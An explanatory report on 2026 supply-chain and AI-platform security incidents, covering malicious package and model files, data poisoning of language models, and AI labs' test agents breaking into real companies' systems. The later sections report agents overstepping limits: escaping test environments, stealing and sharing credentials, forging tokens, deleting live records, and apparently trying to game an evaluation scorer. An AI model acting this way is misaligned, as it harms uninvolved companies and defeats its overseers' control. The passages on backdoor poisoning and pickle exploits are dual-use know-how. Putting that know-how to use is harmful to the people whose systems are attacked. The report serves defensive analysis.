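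Microsoft's researchers found that the attacker had used Red Hat's legitimate publishing process, so the malicious versions carried authentic signatures, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026). A signature can confirm which process released a package, but it offers little protection when an attacker controls what goes into that process.

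Red Hat found no compromised versions in its products. The packages were parts of a web console, and Red Hat released no new version of the console while they were compromised. Its publishing process also removes installation scripts before packages go live in the console. Red Hat didn't expect customers to download the packages directly. However, Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026) reports about 80,000 downloads a week and a likely reach well beyond Red Hat. Neither company separates Red Hat's own automated downloads from other people's, so the number of outside victims is unknown.

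On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 repositories across four of Microsoft's GitHub organisations, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. They all went offline within 105 seconds. The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026) reported that GitHub had contained the attack in that time, but the 105 seconds doesn't include the time between the infection and the shutdown. The headline also says the worm hit 73 repositories. The number infected may be much lower, because OpenSourceMalware thought GitHub had selected the repositories by owner instead of checking each for malware.

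The best evidence of an infection is the malicious change that StepSecurity found, the one with settings for four coding tools. The change appeared under the same contributor's account that attackers had used on 19 May to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity offered three possible explanations:

- Microsoft had not replaced all the account's credentials after the May attack.
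- The contributor had opened an infected repository in an AI coding tool and lost new credentials to the worm.
- The attacker had used someone else's token and forged the contributor's name.

TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) attributes the attack to credentials that nobody had changed. This is a reasonable guess, because attackers regained access to Trivy and Cline that way. But StepSecurity didn't settle on one explanation, and Microsoft confirmed only that it was investigating possible malicious content. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review.

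Miasma can also spread without a registry. The Hacker News describes another case in which attackers put the malware directly into five public repositories, including one for a popular component that displays tables. The security company SafeDep found that the change added no dependencies, so a scanner that checks only a project's list of packages would have missed it. The malware was set to start when a developer opened the repository in one of several coding tools or ran its tests.

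Shutting down Microsoft's repositories also broke software releases at other companies, including some the worm had never reached. One of the repositories held a component that these companies' build systems fetch from GitHub whenever they release software to Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

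## How can a dataset or model file give access to the platform that loads it?

AI developers download models and datasets from public hubs much as they download packages. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Loading one of these files can run a program, even though the files look like data. Any hostile code in the file then runs with the same access as the software that loaded it, before anyone has queried the model.

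A poisoned model, which someone has trained or altered to misbehave in certain situations, is a separate danger. Loading it runs no hostile code, and it can affect other systems only through the tools and data that its user gives it. People easily confuse the two dangers because both can arrive as an ordinary download, but a defence against one may not protect against the other.

### Why loading a file can run code

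Many developers save trained models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing program objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. A file that held only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, couldn't do this. An attacker can add an instruction that runs system commands when someone loads the model. The rest of the file can still produce a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

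*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011 and reports that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use it. Other formats have had similar problems. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes how a layer in older model files from Keras, a neural network library, could contain Python code.

When researchers invent a new model design, the standard libraries can't use its weights, so the model's repository includes Python files that can. A user who switches on a setting called "trust remote code" lets the library download and run those files. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found custom loading code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They also studied more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users mistakenly believed the setting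 only let the library read information about the model.

Datasets can come with loading code too, and their configuration files can contain templates. A template is text with gaps that a program fills by evaluating expressions. If the program evaluates any expression in the file, whoever wrote the file may be able to read secrets from the machine or run code on it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that used both a configuration template and a loader that fetched code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

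### What safer formats and isolation change

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only weights and cannot call functions. This solves the pickle problem for anyone who uses the format. But a repository with safetensors weights can still include Python files, so a user who trusts remote code still faces the same risk.

For people who still need pickle files, PyTorch, the main library for building models, has a restricted loader that lets a file call only functions on an approved list. It became the default in version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model the restricted loader could not load. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library Flair, therefore turn the restriction off so that their models will load, and their users lose the protection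 without having chosen to.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that works out a separate approved list for each library from that library's source code. In their tests, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. It did better than the standard loader, but about a fifth of the harmless models still failed to load, and users under pressure to get a model working may go back to the unsafe method.

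Isolation limits what hostile code can reach if it runs. If a platform loads each file in a temporary space with no stored credentials and no network connection, an attacker who gets code to run there gains little. Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs as of October 2025 and found that none fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. Only Hugging Face had comprehensive automatic scanning of uploads. Models often load on the user's own computer, where the user has to provide the isolation.

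### How many files on public hubs are unsafe?

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, whereas *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3%. Both studies looked at repositories with about 1,000 or more downloads a month, but *DITTO* included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier study covered repositories of any age. Newer projects may well prefer safer formats, but the older pickle files may remain, so the two figures don't show that pickle's overall share has fallen.

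Download counts for repositories containing pickle files don't show how often people load those files. *PickleFuzzer* reports that these repositories had 2.1 billion downloads a month by March 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. Kellas and colleagues attribute about 1.7 billion of these downloads to repositories that also offered a safetensors version.

Most pickle files are probably harmless. Qin and colleagues checked 706 of the 9,544 pickle files in their sample and found nothing malicious. Hugging Face's scanning had labelled 21 of the 706 "unsafe", and the researchers inspected those by hand. The other 685 had no valid scan result. However, the sample came from popular repositories, so it would miss malicious uploads that few people download. Kellas and colleagues cite earlier research that found malicious models on Hugging Face, including some that stole credentials or gave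 an attacker remote control of the computer.

When malicious files are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO. DITTO follows the loading process without carrying out the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to judge what the file is meant to do. The last column of the table is calculated as if one file in 10,000 were malicious and the scanner caught it.

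| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files it flagged | False alarms for each malicious file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% | About 420 |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% | About 2,540 |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% | About 9,960 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | About 70 |

Someone who sees thousands of false alarms will probably start to ignore them. DITTO does much better, and it caught all 92 malicious files in its test. However, its developers assembled the test set themselves, and that set was larger than the one used for the other three rows. DITTO's language model also reads text from the attacker's file, so an attacker could try a prompt injection on it.

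The three existing scanners could not scan seven test files that packaged the pickle in an unusual way, although the loading software would still have opened them. ModelScan also failed to detect either example of a new attack that Qin and colleagues devised.

### When the platform loads the file

On a shared hosting platform, one customer's malicious model may run on infrastructure that also holds other customers' data. In 2024, researchers at Wiz showed that a pickle model uploaded to Hugging Face could run code on its hosting service and potentially reach other customers' models. They found a similar weakness at Replicate, another company that runs models for customers. Both companies have since fixed the weaknesses Wiz reported.

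*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a more recent flaw that affected customers who had uploaded a safe model. The flaw was in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI, its service for running them. The software chose a predictable name for temporary storage and didn't check who owned the storage with that name. This allowed an outsider to receive a customer's model and replace it before Google's service loaded it. The replacement's code would then run in the system serving the customer's model, where it could look for credentials.

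The outsider didn't need access to the customer's account, and the customer didn't have to make any mistake beyond accepting the default settings. Google completed its fix in version 1.148.0 of the software, released on 15 April 2026. Unit 42, where Hadad works, saw no attacks using the flaw, according to The Hacker News.

### Abandoned names and false organisations

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's name and the model's name, and many programs download models using only those two names. If the owner deletes their account, someone else can register the same account name and upload a different model under it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

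The takeover is hardest to notice when a model has moved to another account. Suppose a small company sells its model to a larger one, and the buyer moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing programs keep working. The small company then deletes its account, and an attacker registers the old account name. The redirect stops, and the programs download the attacker's model with no interruption to warn their owners.

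Saraf and Balassiano registered abandoned names of models that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still offered to customers. They uploaded replacements containing code and gained access to the systems that ran them. On Vertex AI, the code ran in a dedicated container with limited access to other systems. On Azure AI Foundry, they got the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a first foothold in the user's cloud environment. After receiving their report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

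A program can avoid this problem by requesting one exact version of a model. Hugging Face identifies each version by a long code calculated from its contents and history. An attacker who takes over the name can't easily supply a different model under the same code, so the download should fail. Saraf and Balassiano also suggest keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage.

A fake organisation can collect files as well as distribute them. In one demonstration, a security researcher registered an organisation on Hugging Face under a real company's name. Employees found it, assumed it was official and uploaded private models, which the researcher could read and alter. Hugging Face gives verified organisations a badge, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that the badge confirms the organisation's identity and doesn't mean anyone has audited its code.

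### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. An account called Open-OSS had copied the model's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The AI security company HiddenLayer explains in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the script fetched malware that stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

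Because users ran the script themselves, the attacker didn't need a malicious model file, and safetensors would not have protected them. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script to replace every credential stored on the computer, including OAuth tokens and cloud keys. Any of these could have given the attacker access to another company's systems.

HiddenLayer reports that the fake OpenAI repository on Hugging Face was downloaded about 244,000 times, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats this figure correctly. Some accounts greatly overstate the number of victims. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending*, for example, cites HiddenLayer for an estimate that 244,000 users ran the malicious script.

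HiddenLayer considers the count of 244,000 downloads almost certainly inflated to make the repository look popular. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns. A genuine download was also harmless unless the person ran the script, which worked only on Windows. HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many computers were infected, and the number could be far below 244,000.

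### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the collection to change what the model learns. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so a backdoored model can pass them.

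Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents might be enough in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

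The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or twice that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models, with three runs for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

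The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every size. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this didn't protect it. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of the largest model's 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

One earlier study had poisoned 0.1% of the training text. For the largest model, this would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

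Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

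These results make poisoning look more practical than before, but the experiment left out much of what a real attacker would face. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to publish them and hope that a developer collected them and didn't filter them out. The researchers also didn't put the poisoned models through the full safety training that developers normally do before release. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model tested was small compared with those of leading AI companies, so it is unknown whether 250 documents would be enough to poison the larger models.

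Later work has studied more complex backdoors. Chu describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight ways of creating them, including some that hijack a model's step-by-step reasoning. Chu also cites NeuroStrike, which attacks individual neurons in safety-trained models. The attack still worked after training on human feedback, which suggests that developers can't rely on that training to remove every hidden weakness.

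### Could a poisoned model open another system?

A poisoned model that writes gibberish doesn't give an attacker access to another system. For that, the attacker would need a backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools, for example by sending an API key to an outside address. The backdoor would have to survive later training, a company would have to give the model suitable permissions, and the trigger would have to reach the model. Souly and colleagues leave such backdoors to future work, so their study doesn't show a poisoned model giving access to another environment, even in the laboratory. They also don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

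The attackers in the best-documented breaches of 2026 used stolen credentials or got their own code to run, according to the affected companies, Vercel, LiteLLM and Hugging Face. They did not need a backdoored model, which is less dependable because it has to meet a trigger first.

If someone did build such a backdoor, the defences against malicious files wouldn't detect it. Safetensors would store the poisoned weights unchanged, and a scanner looking for hostile code would find none. Limits on an agent's permissions would still help, as they do against prompt injection.

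## How did AI labs' test agents reach other companies' systems in 2026?

The malicious dataset that gave access to Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 came from AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Later that month, Anthropic found that its own test agents had also broken into other companies' systems. Like the criminals who broke into Vercel and LiteLLM, the agents often used exposed credentials or exploited software that runs untrusted files.

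### OpenAI's test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can turn a software weakness into a working attack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. Most of the activity came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month.

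Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

The agents left their test environment through a shared internal package service and apparently went to Hugging Face to find the test's answers. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the about 700 agents that joined the attack seemed to want mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

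### Exposed tokens and a machine hosted on Modal

On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the platform. It checked that the accounts could write to Hugging Face, then posted the credentials to the message board for other agents to use. The credentials gave access only to the users' accounts, not to Hugging Face's internal systems.

Agents had done something similar in a separate run on 26 May, when they found six exposed Hugging Face tokens and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

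The agents ran much of the attack from a container (an isolated space for running programs) that belonged to neither company. A customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had used the container to host an application for CyberGym, another security benchmark. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Fortune (2026) that the customer had left the application open, so anyone on the internet could run code there. An agent took full control of the container.

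The customer's application gave access to anyone who found its address, but the agent did not get past the separation between that customer and the rest of Modal. *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Bubna's statement that the agent had not compromised Modal's platform or its isolation, and OpenAI agrees. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face also edited its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal. Modal was involved only as the host of a careless customer, so its other customers had no reason to replace their credentials.

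OpenAI (2026) says in its running statement on the incident that the agents accessed four accounts on four outside services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. The relay was probably the Modal customer's application. The storage account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and the agents got into it with another publicly exposed credential. OpenAI found no sign of harm to that company beyond that account.

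### The dataset that Hugging Face opened

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Programs called workers then open it so that people can view and search its contents on the site. The workers had to open files from strangers, but they also held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker expose private files from its own environment, including some of those credentials. The agent could not yet run commands there. Later that day, an agent used a second weakness to run its own code on a worker.

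In its first notice, on 16 July, Hugging Face described both weaknesses as ways to run code. Its fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes one of them only as a way to read files. The difference matters for anyone who runs a similar service, because even if Hugging Face had stopped datasets from running any code, the file-reading weakness would still have exposed this worker's credentials.

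The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers. They sent instructions to the workers and collected the results through public datasets on Hugging Face, so much of the attack's traffic used ordinary features of the site. The workers were all doing the same job, and a dataset that compromised one could probably compromise another, so the figure of 41 reflects how often the agents repeated the first step. How much further they got depended on what a single worker's credentials gave access to.

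### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its workers in clusters, which are groups of computers that a program called Kubernetes manages. Each worker has a service account in its cluster, and the computer it runs on has a separate identity.

One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied temporary credentials belonging to the computer that hosted its worker. The cluster accepted them and let the agent read details of that computer and the worker, but refused its requests for broader lists and stored secrets. The stolen credentials were genuine, but the damage stayed small because they had few permissions.

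Another agent gained much more access from the same kind of worker. It used the worker's service account to read a secret belonging to the tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, the agent listed about 54 destinations and got an administrator's view of one cluster, though at that point it could only read. The tight limits on the computer's credentials did not prevent this, because a credential with broader permissions was available in the same place.

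By then the agents also had full control of at least one production computer. Early on 12 July, they started a program in a connected cluster, where it had access to the files and network of the computer it ran on. Soon afterwards they started another program in a second connected cluster. Hugging Face had divided its systems into clusters, but access gained in one also worked in others.

The agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from the whole campaign, dated from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, according to the summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds.

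Most of those actions failed, so the total is a better measure of how much the agents tried than of how much harm they did. It's a minimum, since it covers only what Hugging Face could recover. In extracts posted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company attributes the successful path to the unsafe handling of datasets, overly broad access, credentials that stayed valid for too long, and an exposed cloud service from which a program could get the credentials of the computer it ran on.

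### Into the private network and the source code

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging system.

Hugging Face protected its source code partly by restricting which networks could reach it. At first, the agents' base on Modal had no direct connection to Hugging Face's cluster. The agents then used the stolen network credentials to enrol the base in the private network, which got them past the restriction.

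To reach the code, an outsider needed access to the private network and a credential for the repositories. Requiring both is safer than requiring one only if an attacker has to get them from different places. The agents had found both in the systems they had already compromised.

The agents downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they also changed the code in one of them, on a separate branch, and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add a change to the main version). This triggered the repository's automatic checks, which ran a small piece of the agents' code that sent a signal over the network. The agents could therefore run code inside part of Hugging Face's build process.

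Nobody merged the agents' change, released it or put it into production, so it didn't reach Hugging Face's users. OpenAI's report doesn't identify who closed the pull request and deleted the branch, so it's unclear whether a person stopped the change or the agents had finished with it. The outcome could have been much worse. Six weeks earlier, an attacker who could alter source code at Red Hat had used the company's own publishing process to release malicious packages.

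### What the agents took and what they left alone

Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, which it judged from their names and files to be connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about dataset searches.

OpenAI reports that an agent got some of this data on 12 July, when it downloaded a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account. The agent opened the account with a token it had forged using secret signing material stolen from Hugging Face's production systems. A platform uses signing material to recognise its own tokens, so anyone who steals it may be able to forge tokens for accounts they have never had access to. The five datasets reflect what the agents were looking for. An attacker with the same material and a different aim could probably have opened many more accounts.

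The agents also encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. In other cases, they copied rows from private datasets into public ones.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and its container images and published packages were clean. But Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a company can truthfully report that it shipped no unauthorised package even if an intruder had permission to change its code. The draft pull request shows that the intruder at Hugging Face had this permission.

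The agents' behavior prevented some damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, noticed that the agents sent every destructive command to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out. This was lucky for Hugging Face, but it wasn't a safeguard the company could rely on. If the stolen credentials allowed those commands, another agent could have used the credentials to delete real systems.

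### Why Hugging Face's account of the attacker changed

On 16 July, Hugging Face described the attacker as an autonomous agent system and said it didn't know which model the system used. It thought the attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an unrestricted open-weight model. On 27 July, it identified the attacker as OpenAI's test agents and said they had broken in to try to cheat on an evaluation.

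When Hugging Face published the first notice, it had a record of more than 17,000 events showing what the attacker had done. But the attack had come through other people's accounts, a Modal customer's container and public web services, none of which identified the company running the model.

On 20 July, after an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in the Organization 1 account. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's package service. The shared credentials alone could have been a coincidence, because several attackers often steal the same exposed credentials. Together, the three matches were strong evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

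OpenAI publicly identified its models the next day, and Hugging Face included this in its account of 27 July. Hugging Face also confirmed there which customer data the agents had accessed, which it had still been assessing on 16 July. Dubach considers the first notice appropriately cautious. It had left the attacker's identity open, so Hugging Face could add it later without retracting a mistaken accusation.

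The word "agent" can mislead people who compare the two companies' reports. Hugging Face describes a single agent because the activity looked like one continuous campaign from its side. OpenAI could see separate runs, in which agents picked up credentials and methods that other agents had posted. For example, one agent running GPT-5.6 Sol took a Hugging Face credential from the message board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without having to break into a worker itself.

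### The Python package that 15 systems ran

Anthropic's best-documented case involved one agent working alone, and most of the affected companies' systems made contact with it first. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In each one, an agent had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

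In one exercise, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist on PyPI, the public registry. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it.

The agent spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and most email providers required a phone number, so it looked for ways to pay for one, including cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted. It published the package, which stayed on the real registry for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it.

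In that hour, 15 real systems installed the package and ran its code. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package copied that company's credentials and sent them to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database.

At first Anthropic identified only this one system as a security scanner. In a later, fuller assessment, it concluded that security vendors probably ran all 15 and that they had deliberately installed the package in isolated environments to examine it. The figure of 15 is much less alarming in that light, because these systems are designed to run suspicious code and Anthropic reports that only one of them leaked credentials that the agent went on to use.

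PyPI allowed anyone with an account to publish under an unused name, and the scanner had good reason to run the package. The mistake was to leave credentials for a live database where the package's code could read them. Hugging Face's workers had the same weakness because they opened strangers' files where production credentials were accessible. Both companies had expected hostile or faulty files but had not fully isolated them.

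The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, argues against treating this case as ordinary lateral movement. The agent didn't know about the 15 systems and never connected to them. The systems fetched the package from a public registry as part of their normal work. The argument holds for the first step, so a list of the systems an agent can log in to would not have included any of the 15. The next step, from the scanner to the security company's database, was ordinary lateral movement.

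### Did the agent know that the internet was real?

Anthropic has given two conflicting explanations of why the agent did this. In July, the company thought the agent had sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Early in the run, the agent had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

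The later assessment calls this biased reasoning. Researchers showed the agent's tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its written reasoning during the run, the agent had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, but rarely did so while pursuing the task.

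The researchers also restarted the run from points before the agent had committed to the attack and added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The agent became more likely to write that its target might be real, but it was about as likely to go ahead with the attack as before. When they added an unmistakable statement that it was on the public internet, the agent stopped trying to upload the package by the original route. In 22% of those reruns, it looked for a simulated registry to use instead.

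Reminding the model of the rules worked only briefly. When the researchers told it to leave alone any system its task didn't name, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action. If it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. These reruns start partway through an attack, so the figures may not apply to a fresh task. They still suggest that written instructions restrict an agent less reliably than a closed network connection does.

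### Anthropic's other cases

Anthropic has reported four such incidents in exercises built by the same partner, including one from January 2026 that it had missed in its first search. All the agents had been told they had no internet access, and each worked alone.

| Model | What led it to real systems | What it reached | Did it stop once it recognised a real target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It couldn't abort its task | Systems of unnamed outside organisations | Not reported |
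| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company had a name like the fictional target's | Credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Instructions named a missing package | A security vendor's live database | It talked itself out of the idea |
| Internal research model | It couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others | One company's web application and outside accounts | Yes |

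The Opus 4.7 agent did the most direct damage, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. It had identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise.

These agents needed much less skill than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic, they reached the internet through an open path and, in the three cases it described in July, got into companies' systems with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords and using pages that required no sign-in. A company could therefore be exposed to a stray test agent just by leaving an old page open, even if it had nothing as valuable as Hugging Face's clusters.

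In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The access was intentional, so the misconfiguration does not explain this case.

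## How much of this is new to AI?

Anthropic's stray test agents got into companies' systems with methods that human intruders have used for decades. One reading is that such incidents are familiar failures of third-party access and excessive permission, and that focusing on agents obscures the cause. The other is that agents change the problem itself.

If these failures are familiar, a company should spend its security budget on narrowing permissions and revoking old tokens. If agents change the problem, the company still has to do that work, but it may no longer be enough.

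### The case that these are familiar failures

Most of the breaches could have happened without a language model. The intruder at Vercel needed a stolen token with broad permissions, and the thefts at Klue and Anodot didn't involve an agent at all. The original example of a confused deputy was a compiler that ran long before language models existed.

Thieves could also steal on a huge scale without AI agents. In February 2025, North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) treats the theft as a failure of operational security, meaning the everyday handling of people, computers and permissions. The security company describes tested tools and methods that the attackers improved with each victim.

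If the causes are old, the remedies are too: narrower permissions, credentials that expire, and suppliers with no more access than they need. A company that blames the agent may buy a filter for its model and leave a forgotten token in place. Blaming AI can also spare a company embarrassment, because being attacked by a capable AI sounds less careless than having given a supplier access to everything.

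### The case that agents change the problem

Even if all of this is true, agents could still matter, because they may remove what used to keep old weaknesses from doing harm.

One of these was predictability. An ordinary program uses its permissions in the ways its developer wrote down, while an agent chooses how to use them as it runs. An agent with 10 tools can call three different tools in 720 possible sequences (10 × 9 × 8), and with 30 tools there are 24,360. Nearly all of these sequences are harmless, but no reviewer will check them all. An agent also takes instructions from data, so a stranger's email can influence which sequence it chooses, and nobody has a reliable fix for this.

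Attackers also used to have limited time. Suppose each attempt to get from one system to another has a 1% chance of working. An attacker who can afford 10 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting through, and one who can afford 500 has a 99% chance:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

These numbers are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since whatever blocks one often blocks the next. But they show how the same weakness can be a small risk when the attacker is a person and a large one when it is a program that keeps trying. Composio's attacker worked roughly this way, trying many combinations of attacks that a language model had generated. A company that had tolerated an excessive permission for years may have been relying on nobody having the time to find it.

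For any incident, we can ask separately whether the attack path would have existed without AI and whether anyone would have used it as quickly, since the answers can differ.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, though North Korea denies it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarises Binance's report, which traces the attack back to June.

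That month, an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallet systems was looking for an AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that installs software on Macs. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine recruitment site. After two rounds of interviews, the second with the supposed chief executive of a fictitious company, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto his work computer. The test contained malware that Binance's security software missed.

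On 20 October, the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One belonged to the engineer they had attacked in June and held a token for deploying containers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start a container and run a script that got into the transaction-signing service for Binance's wallets.

The signing service approved the thieves' transfers, so they didn't need the keys to the wallets. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, said in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that a secure key hardly matters once someone has compromised the software with permission to sign.

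The AI tool therefore accounts for part of one step in an attack of about five months. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the attack was that the victim had AI. He lists the other elements as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. He calls the attack the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

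Segal is persuasive about the ordinary steps. It's harder to judge how new the remaining step was, because Binance hasn't explained which function of the tool the attackers abused (Mynavi News, *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表*, 2026). The tool may have had access to engineers' computers, in which case an ordinary administration program with the same access would have worked just as well. Or a model may have followed the attackers' instructions and acted for them with authority they lacked. Only the second would be new to AI. Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, but a company would probably do that after either kind of misuse.

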